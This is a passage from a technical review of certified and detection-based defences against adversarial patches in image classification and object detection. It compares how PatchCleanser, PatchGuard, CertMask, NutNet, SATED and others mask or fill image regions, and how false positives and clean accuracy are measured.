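| P1 | 83.8% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| P2 | 79.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| P3 | 79.6% | 84.6% | 91.8% |
| T-SEA | 77.2% | 76.5% | 80.8% |

Generative repainting scored highest every time, beating black by between 1.5 points (on OBJ) and 13.3 points (on P2). Classical inpainting beat black on P2 and P3 but lost to it on the other three, so smoothly continuing the surroundings is not reliably better than leaving an obvious hole.

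The two studies may disagree because their masks differed in quality. Zheng and colleagues used each defence's own masks, and several of the defences located patches poorly. If part of the patch remains visible, or the mask covers half the person, changing the fill will not help much. SATED's masks were far more accurate in its developers' tests, so the fill accounts for more of the remaining error. The generative model that Jing and colleagues used was also newer and followed written instructions.

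Those instructions complicate the comparison because they let the fill draw on the language model's interpretation of the scene as well as on the visible pixels, which the other two fills cannot do. In an example that Jing and colleagues print, the language model generates an instruction for the image model to remove the patches from four people.

Both comparisons used attacked images, where the fill replaces a patch. On a clean image, the fill replaces real content, so a fill that raises the score on attacked images could still be the wrong choice for clean ones.

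### How a generated fill can invent evidence

An image model fills a hole with whatever is likely, given what surrounds it. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026), researchers hid the middle of a picture of a line and gave the rest to a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. When the two visible pieces lined up, the network generally drew a line between them. One of the test pictures had a real gap in the line behind the mask. Its visible part can look the same as that of an unbroken line, so the network cannot distinguish the two.

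Larger generative models make more detailed guesses, but they face the same problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if someone masks a dog's snout, a generative model may draw another snout. This might help a defence, since the dog very probably had one. But if a patch detector wrongly flags a child standing in front of a parked van, the most likely content for the hole, judging by its surroundings, is more van. The repainted picture then shows the van without the child and, unlike a black rectangle, gives no sign that anything is missing.

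A result in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Kazoom, Birman and Hadar, 2024) shows how much a generated fill can add. They tested YOLOv5, an object detector, on 403 COCO photographs, each with one main object and a patch at the centre of that object. They recorded its confidence in the correct class, counting it as zero when the detector chose the wrong class.

Average confidence was 81.1% on the original photographs and 63.2% with the patch. Blacking out the patch raised it only to 66.0%, while classical inpainting with the same masks raised it to 79.5%. Repainting with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in small steps, raised it to 84.8%, higher than before the attack. In one example, YOLOv5 identified a bear with 87% confidence in the original photograph and 95% in the repainted one.

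The researchers explain that the diffusion model often reconstructs an object's features more clearly than the original image shows them. But the patch hid part of the bear, so the repainted photograph contained less information about that particular bear than the original. The object detector's extra confidence must come from what the diffusion model learned from other images. The diffusion model may have drawn a more typical bear, with clearer fur or a cleaner outline. This is useful when the animal is a bear, but if the visible parts suggest the wrong object, the same process could make the detector more confident in a wrong answer.

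The study has some weaknesses. Photographs with one main object are easy to complete. It is also unclear from the written procedure whether the diffusion model changed only the masked area or the whole photograph. If it changed the whole photograph, some of the gain may come from general sharpening. The abstract reports a 5.05% improvement from classical inpainting, but the results table implies about 20% on the same scale.

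### What training on masked images can and cannot do

A defender can also keep the same fill and retrain the model. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out at random. The retrained network changed its answers far less often when they removed squares in the test. ViT-S, retrained with half its tokens dropped, behaved much as it had before retraining.

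In ordinary training photographs, a grid of black squares appears mainly in pictures of crosswords and similar objects, so it is good evidence for those classes. Once black squares appear in training pictures of every class, they no longer help to distinguish the classes, so the network is no longer trained to rely on them. It is also trained to classify objects from whatever remains visible. Some defences that mask every region in turn train the network this way, using their own masks.

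Many standard training recipes have a similar effect by accident, because they blank out random parts of the training images with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost much less accuracy as they removed parts of the image. When they covered whole objects, its average accuracy with black or grey was about the same as with layer masking, or higher.

Some of the bias remained, as the network still seemed to use the shape of the hole to identify sunglasses and megaliths. Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that more training will not easily fix this, because an object's outline does help to identify it. Grey fill also tended to work best with this network, which had been trained on images with grey holes, so a defender should use the same fill in training and in operation.

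Training cannot restore the information that the mask removed. Crates and pizzas fill most of their photographs, and accuracy on them was low with every masking method once the object was covered. Retraining also removes one of the main advantages of region-removing defences, their ability to protect an unmodified model.

### Do current models still show the bias?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the problem persists, although there is less evidence about the newest models. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked photographs that ResNet-50 assigns to plausible but wrong classes, while vision transformers classify them correctly when the masked tokens are dropped. These selected examples show that ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, still has the bias, but they do not show how common it is among its successors.

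Transformers should lose less accuracy, even when the removed region is filled with black. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out at random. That result is for classifiers. An object detector also has to place a box around each object, which may be harder when the removed region covers the object's edge.

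*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) still treats the bias as a problem that needs a practical solution. It says that retraining a model or changing its design often works, but is impractical for many large pretrained models. Neither is possible when a model's owner offers it only through an online interface. A defender of such a model can't drop its tokens or mask its layers, and can only choose how to fill the removed region.

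## What is lost when a defence masks every region in turn?

*PatchCleanser* masks every part of an image in turn and has no patch detector, so a patterned coat cannot cause a false detection. It loses accuracy on clean images when a mask hides the one detail that separates the right label from a wrong one. The defence performs very differently on speed-limit signs than on photographs of animals and everyday objects, because the signs depend on a single detail and such photographs seldom do.

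### How large the masks have to be

The defender starts with an estimate of the largest patch an attacker might use, p pixels on a side. The masks must form a covering set, which means that wherever a patch of that size lands, at least one mask hides all of it. A mask at every possible position would do this, but a 224 by 224 image has about 40,000 positions for a mask of 24 by 24 pixels, and the classifier has to run once for each. Xiang and colleagues instead move the mask in steps of s pixels and enlarge it to close the gaps. The side of each mask is

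m = p + s − 1

In a single row of pixels, one mask covers pixels 0 to m − 1 and the next starts at pixel s. A patch p pixels wide that starts at pixel s − 1 sticks out of the second mask by one pixel, so the first mask has to cover all of it. The patch ends at pixel p + s − 2, so m must be at least p + s − 1.

For a patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image, p is 32. The standard setting uses a 6 by 6 grid of masks, which gives a step of 33 pixels and a mask 64 pixels wide. Each mask covers about 8% of the image, so even the mask that hides the patch removes three times as many harmless pixels as adversarial ones.

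Using fewer masks saves time but makes each one larger. With a 2 by 2 grid, each mask is 128 pixels wide and covers a third of the image.

### The three cases

The classifier first labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. What happens next depends on the answers.

1. **All 36 answers agree.** The defence returns that answer.
2. **Some answers differ from the majority, and one of them holds up.** The defence takes each copy that gave a minority answer and covers it again with each of the 36 masks. If the answer stays the same every time, the defence returns it, however many copies disagreed in the first round.
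3. **No minority answer holds up.** The defence returns the majority answer.

A simple majority vote would fail because the patch stays visible in most copies, and the attacker can control the model's predictions on them. The second round of masking tests whether a minority prediction came from a copy without the patch. If the first mask hid the patch, the second masks cover only clean content, and the prediction should not change. If it missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the prediction should change.

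### Why two masks give a proof

Xiang and colleagues prove that if the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks from the set, no patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong label for that image. A set of 36 masks has 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself.

- **Case 1.** At least one first-round mask hides the whole patch. That copy is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong label.
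- **Case 2.** Suppose a minority answer is wrong. One of the second masks hides the patch, which leaves a clean image with two masks, and the classifier labels it correctly. The answer has changed, so the defence rejects it.
- **Case 3.** Suppose the majority answer is wrong. The copy whose mask hides the patch then has the right label, in the minority, and it keeps that label under every second mask. The defence would already have returned it in case 2.

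The condition depends only on the clean image, so a tester can check it without designing an attack. But the tester needs the true label, so the proof applies to labelled test images and not to new camera frames.

The defence's errors on clean images all fall on images that it cannot certify. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, as certification requires, it also gives the right label under every single mask, and the defence returns that label in case 1.

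### How a clean speed-limit sign becomes the wrong one

Suppose a camera photographs an 80 km/h sign with no patch on it, and the undefended classifier labels it correctly. In 35 of the 36 masked copies, enough of the digits remain visible for the classifier to predict "80". In the remaining copy, a mask near the centre covers the 8, leaving a red ring, a white disc and a 0, and the classifier predicts "30".

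The defence now adds each of the 36 masks to this copy in turn. None of them can restore the 8, so the classifier may well answer "30" every time. If it does, the defence returns "30" and discards 35 correct answers.

The defence cannot detect this mistake from the answers alone, because a real attack can produce the same ones. If someone put a patch on a 30 km/h sign to make it read as 80, the copies with the patch in view would give "80". The copy with the patch covered would correctly give "30" and keep giving it under further masking. A rule that returns "30" for this attacked sign must also return "30" for a clean 80 sign that produces the same answers.

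The defence can still classify an "80" sign correctly when a mask hides the first digit. Without that digit, the classifier has little information to distinguish 30 from 50, and a second mask elsewhere on the sign may change its prediction from one to the other. If it does, the defence rejects the minority answer and returns "80". This is probably why clean accuracy falls much less than the number of misleading masks would suggest.

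Xiang and colleagues also tested a faster method that drops this safeguard. When the predictions under two masks differ, the method applies both masks to one copy of the image and keeps whichever prediction comes up again. It certifies the same images, but its clean accuracy is lower because a wrong minority prediction no longer has to stay the same under all 36 second masks.

### Ordinary photographs lose little

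*PatchCleanser* lowered the clean accuracy of each of three classifiers on ImageNet by less than one percentage point when its masks were sized for a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Classifier | Undefended | Defended | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |

Clean accuracy also stayed high when Xiang and colleagues made the masks much larger. They prepared the defence for patches of 112 by 112 pixels, so the formula gave masks that each covered about a third of the image. The transformer still classified more than 80% of clean images correctly, although certified accuracy fell to 20.5%. Certified accuracy falls first because an image loses certification if the model misclassifies it under any one of the 666 pairs of masks, whereas a clean error requires a wrong answer to get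 through the second round.

In a test on 5,000 images, using fewer, larger masks saved time but lowered accuracy, especially certified accuracy. With 36 masks, the defence had 83.8% clean accuracy and 62.2% certified accuracy, and took 672 milliseconds per image. With four large masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but clean accuracy fell to 82.7% and certified accuracy to 44.3%. The undefended transformer takes about 17 milliseconds per image.

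A mask covering 8% of a photograph rarely hides a dog's head, legs, coat and tail all at once. Smaller objects are easier to hide, and certified accuracy was generally lower for them. It also varied widely between classes. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of hamsters but only 4% of those of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed. ImageNet has separate classes for several similar Swiss breeds, so the label may depend on a few markings.

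### Signs and house numbers lose much more

In the preprint *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran the same defence on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They tested two classifiers, a small convolutional network and the much larger ResNet-50, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The table includes results for "mask-aware" training, which they propose as a remedy.

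| Classifier and training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

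With normal training, the defence lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy on signs by 3.1 points, compared with a loss of 0.9 points on ImageNet. Because the undefended network made only 8 errors per 1,000 signs, this drop raised the number of errors almost fivefold, to 39.

Saxena and colleagues traced the problem to the centre of the sign. When they applied one mask at a time to the small network, the error rate was about 3% for masks at the border of the image and between 50% and 59% for the four masks over the centre. With this network, the defence could not certify any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test set.

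The defence also lowered accuracy under attack, by 2.0 points for ResNet-50 and 3.3 for the small network, because its masks caused more errors than they prevented. This was partly because the attack was weak, and the undefended ResNet-50 still classified three out of four signs correctly. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images, a patch attack with the same number of optimisation steps reduced an undefended transformer's accuracy to 1.7%. The defence had far more errors to correct in that test, and it raised accuracy to 77.2%.

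The same problem occurs with house numbers. Xiang and colleagues had already tested *PatchCleanser* on photographs of them in 2021, and with a normally trained ResNet it certified 0.9% of the images. A digit, like a speed limit, can look like a different one when a small part of it is masked.

### Training the classifier on the defence's own masks

Saxena and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the classifier. During training, they cover every image with two masks from the defence's own set. Half of the time, they choose the first mask only from the 16 nearest the centre, because those cause the most errors. They choose the second at random. The mask set and the decision rule stay the same, so the proof still holds.

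Certified accuracy for ResNet-50 rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and accuracy under attack rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. But clean accuracy with the defence on fell further, from 96.1% to 93.7%. The complete system is 5.5 percentage points less accurate on clean signs than a normally trained ResNet-50 with no defence.

Part of that loss comes from the training. The retrained network never received a complete sign during training, and it is less accurate even on uncovered signs (97.9% against 99.2%). The masks account for the rest, and they now lower accuracy by 4.2 points instead of 3.1. One possible reason is that a network trained to keep its answer when part of the sign is missing will also keep a wrong answer, and a wrong answer that stays the same gets through the second round. The evidence for this is weak, because the small network lost 4.1 points to the masks with either kind of training.

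It is also unclear what the retrained network relies on. If a mask covers only part of the digits, the visible edges may be enough to identify them, but if it completely covers the digit that distinguishes the sign from others, a correct answer has to come from something else in the photograph. Saxena and colleagues say the aim is to make the network rely on cues away from the centre. Some of those cues might be accidents of the dataset, such as the kind of background behind a certain sign, and would not help on a different road. Testing the network on signs from another collection would show whether it relies on such accidents.

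The comparison may overstate the benefit of mask-aware training. Saxena and colleagues label their normally trained baseline the original *PatchCleanser*, but Xiang and colleagues by default trained their classifiers with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. On house numbers, Cutout alone raised certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3% for the ResNet and from 18.4% to 71.7% for the transformer. Clean accuracy also rose slightly for both. Without a Cutout baseline on traffic signs, we can't tell how much better training with the defence's own masks is than training with Cutout.

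Saxena and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested 2,000 of the 12,630 available images and trained each network once per setting. A gain of 55 points in certified accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, but a fall of 2 points under attack could be. They also added every patch digitally rather than photographing printed stickers.

They also designed each patch to fool the undefended network, not the defence. The figure of 85.7% is therefore the accuracy against an attacker who does not know about the masks or ignores them. A better attack could lower it, but not below the certified 60.0%. In the ImageNet test by Xiang and colleagues, doubling the optimisation steps and trying ten patch locations instead of one lowered the defended accuracy from 77.2% to 69.9%. The certified accuracy for those images was 63.6%.

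### When the network costs more than the mask

A defence can have poor clean accuracy for reasons that have little to do with masking. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reported 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet for 2% patches, while an ordinary ResNet-50 at the time reached 76.1%. PatchGuard does mask harmless content, but that alone does not show that the masks caused the 21.5-point gap.

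*PatchGuard* masks internal features instead of pixels. It uses BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on an area of only 17 by 17 pixels. In ResNet-50 itself, each feature can depend on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole image, so a small patch can affect nearly all of them. In BagNet-17, the patch can reach only the features whose small areas overlap it. The side of the affected block of features is at most

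w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Again, p is the side of the patch, and r is the side of the area each feature depends on. The distance in pixels between neighbouring areas is now s, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch with r = 17 and s = 8, the block is 6 by 6 features in a grid of 26 by 26.

Each feature contributes some evidence for each class, and an ordinary network adds it all up. A patch changes the prediction by producing a few very large values. *PatchGuard* sets negative evidence to zero, removes the 6 by 6 block with the most evidence for each class, adds up the rest and predicts the class with the highest total. If an attacker makes the evidence for a wrong class large enough to matter, *PatchGuard* removes the block that contains it.

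In the standard setting, *PatchGuard* removes a block of features from every image, attacked or clean, so its false positive rate, counted by images, is 100%. Yet accuracy on clean Imagenette images was 95.0% with this removal and 95.5% without it. Xiang and colleagues explain that the network's answer seldom depends on one block of features. The missingness bias caused by blacked-out pixels is also unlikely, because *PatchGuard* removes features only after the network has extracted them all.

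*PatchGuard* could have been more selective by removing a block only if it held more than a set share of the evidence for a class. However, a threshold that flagged only 0.7% of clean images lowered certified accuracy from 86.7% to 68.0%. Removing part of every clean image was the better choice here, since it lowered clean accuracy by half a point.

BagNet-17's accuracy without any defence shows where the rest of the loss comes from. The patches cover 2% of the image, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes.

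| Dataset | ResNet, undefended | BagNet-17, undefended | BagNet-17 with *PatchGuard* | Lost by changing network | Lost by adding the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 56.5% | 54.6% | 19.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Imagenette | 99.6% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 3.7 points | 0.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 11.6 points | 1.5 points |

The last column includes every effect of the defence, not just the removal of blocks. On ImageNet, about nine-tenths of the loss comes from using a network that processes the image through a 17-pixel window. A window that size can capture fur or brick, but the network never combines distant parts of the image into the outline of an animal. The special training that Xiang and colleagues used to improve certification did not cause the loss, since clean accuracy with conventional training was 54.4%.

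More precise masks could therefore recover at most about two percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* avoids the larger loss by using an ordinary network, which allowed it to reach 83.9% a year later.

### A single round of smaller masks

*CertMask* tries to avoid the second round. It places its masks so that every possible patch position lies completely inside k of them, with k = 6 in the main tests. If every masked copy gets the same label, the defence returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly k times, it returns that one, assuming these are the k copies in which the patch is hidden. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

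On ImageNet with 2% patches, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy for a vision transformer, 0.3 points below the undefended model, and 75.5% certified accuracy. *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% and 62.1% with the same type of network. The improvement may come partly from smaller masks, which measure 48 pixels on a side instead of 64. Each covers about 5% of the image, so it is less likely to hide something important.

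With masks for 3% patches, raising k from 1 to 6 increased clean accuracy from 82.0% to 84.5% but reduced certified accuracy from 78.6% to 74.0%. Clean accuracy may be lower at k = 1 because the defence then returns any label that appears exactly once, so a single mask over the 8 on a speed-limit sign is enough to change the prediction from 80 to 30. At k = 6, the wrong label has to appear exactly six times.

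*CertMask* claims a large saving in computation because the number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to its square. But small masks must be placed close together, so the defence needs many more of them. For a 32-pixel patch, 48-pixel masks and k = 6, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. *PatchCleanser* uses 36 masks and needs at most 666 runs, or only 36 when the first 36 predictions agree.

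An attacker also appears able to exploit the voting rule. Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a picture of a dog "cat". The classifier labels the six copies whose masks hide the whole patch "dog", and it may do the same for a seventh copy whose mask hides most of the patch. If it does, no label appears exactly six times, and the defence returns the majority label, "cat". *PatchCleanser* has a second round because an attacker can manipulate the copies in which some of the patch remains. The theorems in the body of the *CertMask* paper prove that the masks cover each position often enough, but they don't prove that the vote returns the correct label. The figure of 75.5% needs independent confirmation before anyone treats it as a guarantee.

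### Raising an alert instead of answering

When the masked copies disagree, a defence can also raise an alert instead of giving a label. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) introduced a defence of this kind, which moves a mask over the whole image and treats inconsistent predictions as a sign of attack. Certified accuracy is a weaker guarantee for such a defence, because it counts every image for which an attack must either fail or set off the alert.

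The alert never replaces a correct label with a wrong one, but a clean image that triggers it gets no answer. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) lists three settings of Minority Reports on CIFAR-10. The least sensitive setting gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, the middle one 90.6% and 62.1%, and the most sensitive 78.8% and 77.6%. The setting with the strongest guarantee therefore had almost 14 points lower clean accuracy than the least sensitive one.

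*PatchGuard++* applies the same idea to the features of a BagNet, so it needs only about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports. It removes each block of features in turn and raises an alert if the label changes and the network's confidence in the new label exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises alerts on more clean images. On ImageNet, with 2% patches, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 45.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 56.1%.

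Xiang and Mittal argue that alerts make sense when someone can respond to them, as when a car hands control back to its driver. But an attacker could trigger the alert every time, an objection the two later raised in the *PatchCleanser* paper. This is easier than forcing a particular wrong label, since any patch that makes the masked copies disagree is enough. Certified accuracy does not reflect the problem because it counts each of those alerts as a success.

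The advantage in certified accuracy also depends on how much clean accuracy the operator will give up. When Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks on ImageNet, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images. When both defences had about 84% clean accuracy, each certified roughly 60%, and PatchCleanser always gave an answer.

In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, the small network was wrong on only about 2% of clean traffic signs when they were uncovered, but on 59% under the worst central mask. A defence that raised an alert whenever a mask changed the answer would therefore raise false alerts on more than half of all clean signs. A confidence threshold would suppress some of those alerts, but also some of the alerts for real patches. *PatchCleanser*, with the same network and masks of the same size, returned the right label for 93.8% of the clean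 signs.

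## Does a small drop in the clean score mean that little was wrongly removed?

*PatchCleanser* hides an area of known size in every image, but the area that a patch detector flags varies from image to image. Papers on defences that use patch detectors usually report the effect on clean images only as a change in the object detector's average precision. A small drop means the object detector still finds the objects labelled in the test set, but the defence may have removed much of the rest of the image.

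Jing and colleagues argue in *False Positives Matter* that a small drop in the clean score does not mean that little was wrongly removed. On INRIA Person, a set of photographs of people, NutNet lowered the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, only from 97.1% to 97.0%. Yet when the researchers added an adversarial patch called Ivysaur, NutNet removed a noticeable amount of harmless content from 99.65% of the photographs. The published percentages fit a test set of 288 images, so that is probably all but one.

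### Why the score hardly moves

In these tests, a detection counts as correct if the predicted box and the labelled box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, meaning that the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. If the test scores only people, painting over a shop window doesn't lower the score unless the object detector then reports a person there. Painting over a face may not lower it either, because the detector can still place the box from the rest of the body.

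Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested YOLOv2, an older object detector, on INRIA photographs with plain grey squares placed on the people. Their results, in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, the paper that introduced NutNet, give an idea of how much of a person can be covered before the score collapses. The height of each square was set as a fraction of the diagonal of the person's box. The middle column below converts this to area for a box twice as tall as it is wide.

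| Height of square / diagonal of box | Share of box covered | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| No square | 0% | 84.7% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 79.8% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 75.1% |
| 0.30 | 23% | 67.2% |
| 0.35 | 31% | 52.4% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 33.4% |

Covering a tenth of the box cost about 5 points, and a tenth is more than enough to hide a face.

The change in the clean score also depends on the object detector. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, NutNet lowered the clean mAP of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, from 94.8% to 90.8%, but raised that of YOLOv8n from 96.4% to 96.8%. NutNet edits the image without using the detector that follows. If all three detectors tested received the photographs at the same size, the same missing pixels lowered the score by 4 points with DETR and barely changed it with the other two.

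The size of the drop also depends on which kinds of object the score counts. Lin and colleagues also ran Jedi, the entropy-based defence, on clean images with YOLOv2. On INRIA, where only people counted, AP fell from 84.7% to 83.9%. On COCO, where 80 kinds of object counted, mAP fell from 38.0% to 21.1%, a loss of more than two-fifths of the score. The photographs differ too, so the longer list of objects may not explain the whole gap. But someone who saw only the person score would have concluded that Jedi was almost harmless.

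### Six measures of the mask

Jing and colleagues propose scoring the mask directly. For each attacked image, let P be the number of pixels the defence removed and G the number of pixels in the true patches. Of the removed pixels, T lie inside the patches and F lie outside, so P = T + F. For a single patch, intersection over area (IoA) is the share of its pixels that the defence removed.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
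|---|---|---|
| False positive pixel ratio | ΣF / ΣP, summed over all images | Wrong share of everything removed |
| False positive image ratio | Share of images with F > 0.1 × T | How many images lose a noticeable amount of harmless content |
| Patch recall | Share of patches with IoA ≥ 0.5 | How many patches the defence at least half covers |
| Recalled mIoA | Mean IoA of those patches | How fully it covers the patches it finds |
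| mIoU | Mean over images of T / (P + G − T) | Overlap of mask and patches, lowered by both kinds of error |
| mPrecision | Mean over images of T / P | Correct share of what was removed, image by image |

In set notation, F is |Pred ∩ GTᶜ|, where Pred is the mask, GT is the true patch area and GTᶜ is everything outside that area. Plain-text copies of the paper lack the raised c, which makes the formula for F identical to the one for T.

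The first two measures are useful because Lin and colleagues had evaluated masks only by T / G, the share of the true patch that the defence removed. NutNet scored 0.97, against 0.53 for SAC, the segmentation-based defence, and 0.39 for Jedi. But a mask that blanked the entire photograph would score 1, the maximum, so NutNet's score doesn't show how many false positives it produced. Patch recall and recalled mIoA have the same weakness, so they mean little on their own.

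### What the measures found

The table combines two sets of results for the Ivysaur patch from Jing and colleagues. The mAP figures are for Faster R-CNN, and SATED is the defence they propose.

| Defence | Clean mAP | mAP with patch | False positive image ratio | False positive pixel ratio | Patch recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 87.2% | – | – | – |
| SAC | 97.1% | 87.5% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 0.43% |
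| Jedi | 96.6% | 87.1% | 13.89% | 75.42% | 7.14% |
| PAD | 97.0% | 92.8% | 88.19% | 56.86% | 56.49% |
| NutNet | 97.0% | 88.4% | 99.65% | 69.07% | 65.23% |
| SATED | 97.0% | 95.4% | 4.86% | 3.70% | 64.72% |

All five defences have a clean mAP within half a point of the undefended model's, and PAD, NutNet and SATED have identical scores. But the share of images with noticeable false positives ranges from about 5% to almost 100% across the five defences.

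SAC's low false positive figures mean little here, because it found fewer than one patch in 200, and a defence that never removes anything has no false positives.

NutNet and SATED make a fairer comparison, because they found almost the same share of the patches. SATED's mAP was 7 points higher. Fewer false positives may be part of the reason, but SATED also covered more of the area of the patches it found (92% against 75%) and filled the holes with generated content.

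With the Flower patch, another natural-looking design, NutNet found 85% of the patches but again had noticeable false positives in 99.65% of the images. The mAP fell below the undefended level with every object detector: from 79.7% to 72.8% with Faster R-CNN, from 94.2% to 86.2% with YOLOv8n, and from 90.8% to 77.8% with DETR. With a third patch, P1, NutNet found only 8% of the patches, and 90% of the pixels it removed were harmless. Even so, Faster R-CNN lost only 1.8 points compared with no defence. The number of false positives alone therefore does not predict how much they will reduce the person score.

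### Reading the false positive figures

The false positive pixel ratio is the share of removed pixels that were harmless. It is easy to misread as the share of harmless pixels that a defence removes. Three invented cases, each in an image of one million pixels, show how much the two shares can differ.

| Patch size | Removed correctly | Removed wrongly | False positive pixel ratio | Harmless pixels lost |
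|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 20,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 75% | 0.15% |

The two right-hand columns rank the cases in opposite orders. Jing and colleagues divided the errors by the number of removed pixels so that a large image would not dilute them. This is reasonable, but it makes a defence that removes few pixels look bad if most of them were wrongly removed. Jedi on the Ivysaur images is probably such a case. Its ratio is higher than NutNet's, but it left most photographs without a noticeable false positive.

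The threshold for the image ratio depends on how much of the patch the defence found. Suppose a mask covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels exactly, plus a border one pixel wide. The border adds 132 pixels, more than a tenth of 1,024, so the image counts as having noticeable false positives. Around a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the border would have to be three pixels wide. If the defence misses the patch completely, one wrongly removed pixel is enough. Masks that extend slightly past the patch could therefore account for some of NutNet's 99.65%, but they are unlikely to account for most of it, since NutNet removed more than two harmless pixels for every patch pixel.

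*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, counting an image as a false positive when the wrongly removed pixels exceed 1%, 3% or 5% of the whole image. Suppose a defence fully removes a 1,000-pixel patch from a one-megapixel image, along with 200 harmless pixels. Jing and colleagues would count this image as a false positive, but Wang and colleagues would not, since 200 pixels are 0.02% of the image. If the patch had 200,000 pixels and the defence wrongly removed 15,000 others, or 1.5% of the image, only Wang and colleagues would count it, at the 1% threshold. Rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable. Wang and colleagues' definition is closer to the damage a viewer would notice.

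Precision can also be misleading. On the Ivysaur images, 93% of all the pixels SAC removed were correct, but its mPrecision was only 19%. This is probably because SAC left most images untouched and each empty mask scored zero. If so, both missed patches and false positives lower mPrecision.

A more serious limitation is that Jing and colleagues counted false positives only on images with a patch. Their measures do not work on clean images, because T is zero without a patch. One wrongly removed pixel is then enough for an image to be counted, and the pixel ratio is 100% for any mask. The natural measure for a clean image is P divided by the number of pixels in the image, but the paper does not report it.

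The clean result is probably similar for NutNet. Its reconstruction test treats each small block of the image separately and, as Lin and colleagues describe it, uses fixed thresholds. A patch in one block should not affect whether the test flags a shop window in another, so most of the false positives would remain without the patch. PAD could behave differently because it ranks the pixels of an image against each other.

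Jing and colleagues were also promoting SATED, and they ran the competing defences themselves. Their results are more credible because they reported noticeable false positives in about nine out of ten images for PAD, their own earlier defence, and because other researchers found similar recall. Wang and colleagues, who were also promoting their own defence, tested against LAP, the attack that produced the Flower patch. They measured a recall of 1.4% for SAC, 5.7% for Jedi and 40.0% for PAD, while Jing and colleagues measured 4.1%, 5.2% and 55.2% against Flower. The lower figure for PAD is to be expected, because Wang and colleagues required an IoU above 0.5, which penalises masks that are too large.

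### A task that scores the whole picture

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, building or person, so removing a shop window can directly lower the score. Jing and colleagues attacked BiSeNet, a segmentation model, on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The noisy patches were easy to find, and every defence found them all, so differences in recall cannot explain the results. The segmentation score is again called mIoU, but here it measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class.

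| Defence | False positive pixel ratio | Score, patch of 150 × 300 pixels | Score, patch of 300 × 600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 40.6% |
| SATED | 0.4% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| SAC | 10.4% | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| PAD | 57.5% | 55.5% | 50.2% |
| NutNet | 65.8% | 52.3% | 43.9% |
| Jedi | 80.6% | 51.7% | 43.8% |

With the smaller patch, defences scored lower when a larger share of what they removed was harmless. Jedi removed about four harmless pixels for every patch pixel. Both Jedi and NutNet left the model worse off than having no defence against the patch. With the larger patch, the undefended model did so badly that every defence helped.

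This is some of the paper's best evidence that false positives affect a model as well as a person who wants to use the picture later. The defences also fill holes differently, so the ratio may not be the only cause.

### A benchmark that points the other way

Zheng and colleagues, in a benchmark presented at ICCV in 2025, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about what to measure. They tested the 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. Their results show that ranking defences by how accurately they locate patches, as some earlier papers did, can be misleading.

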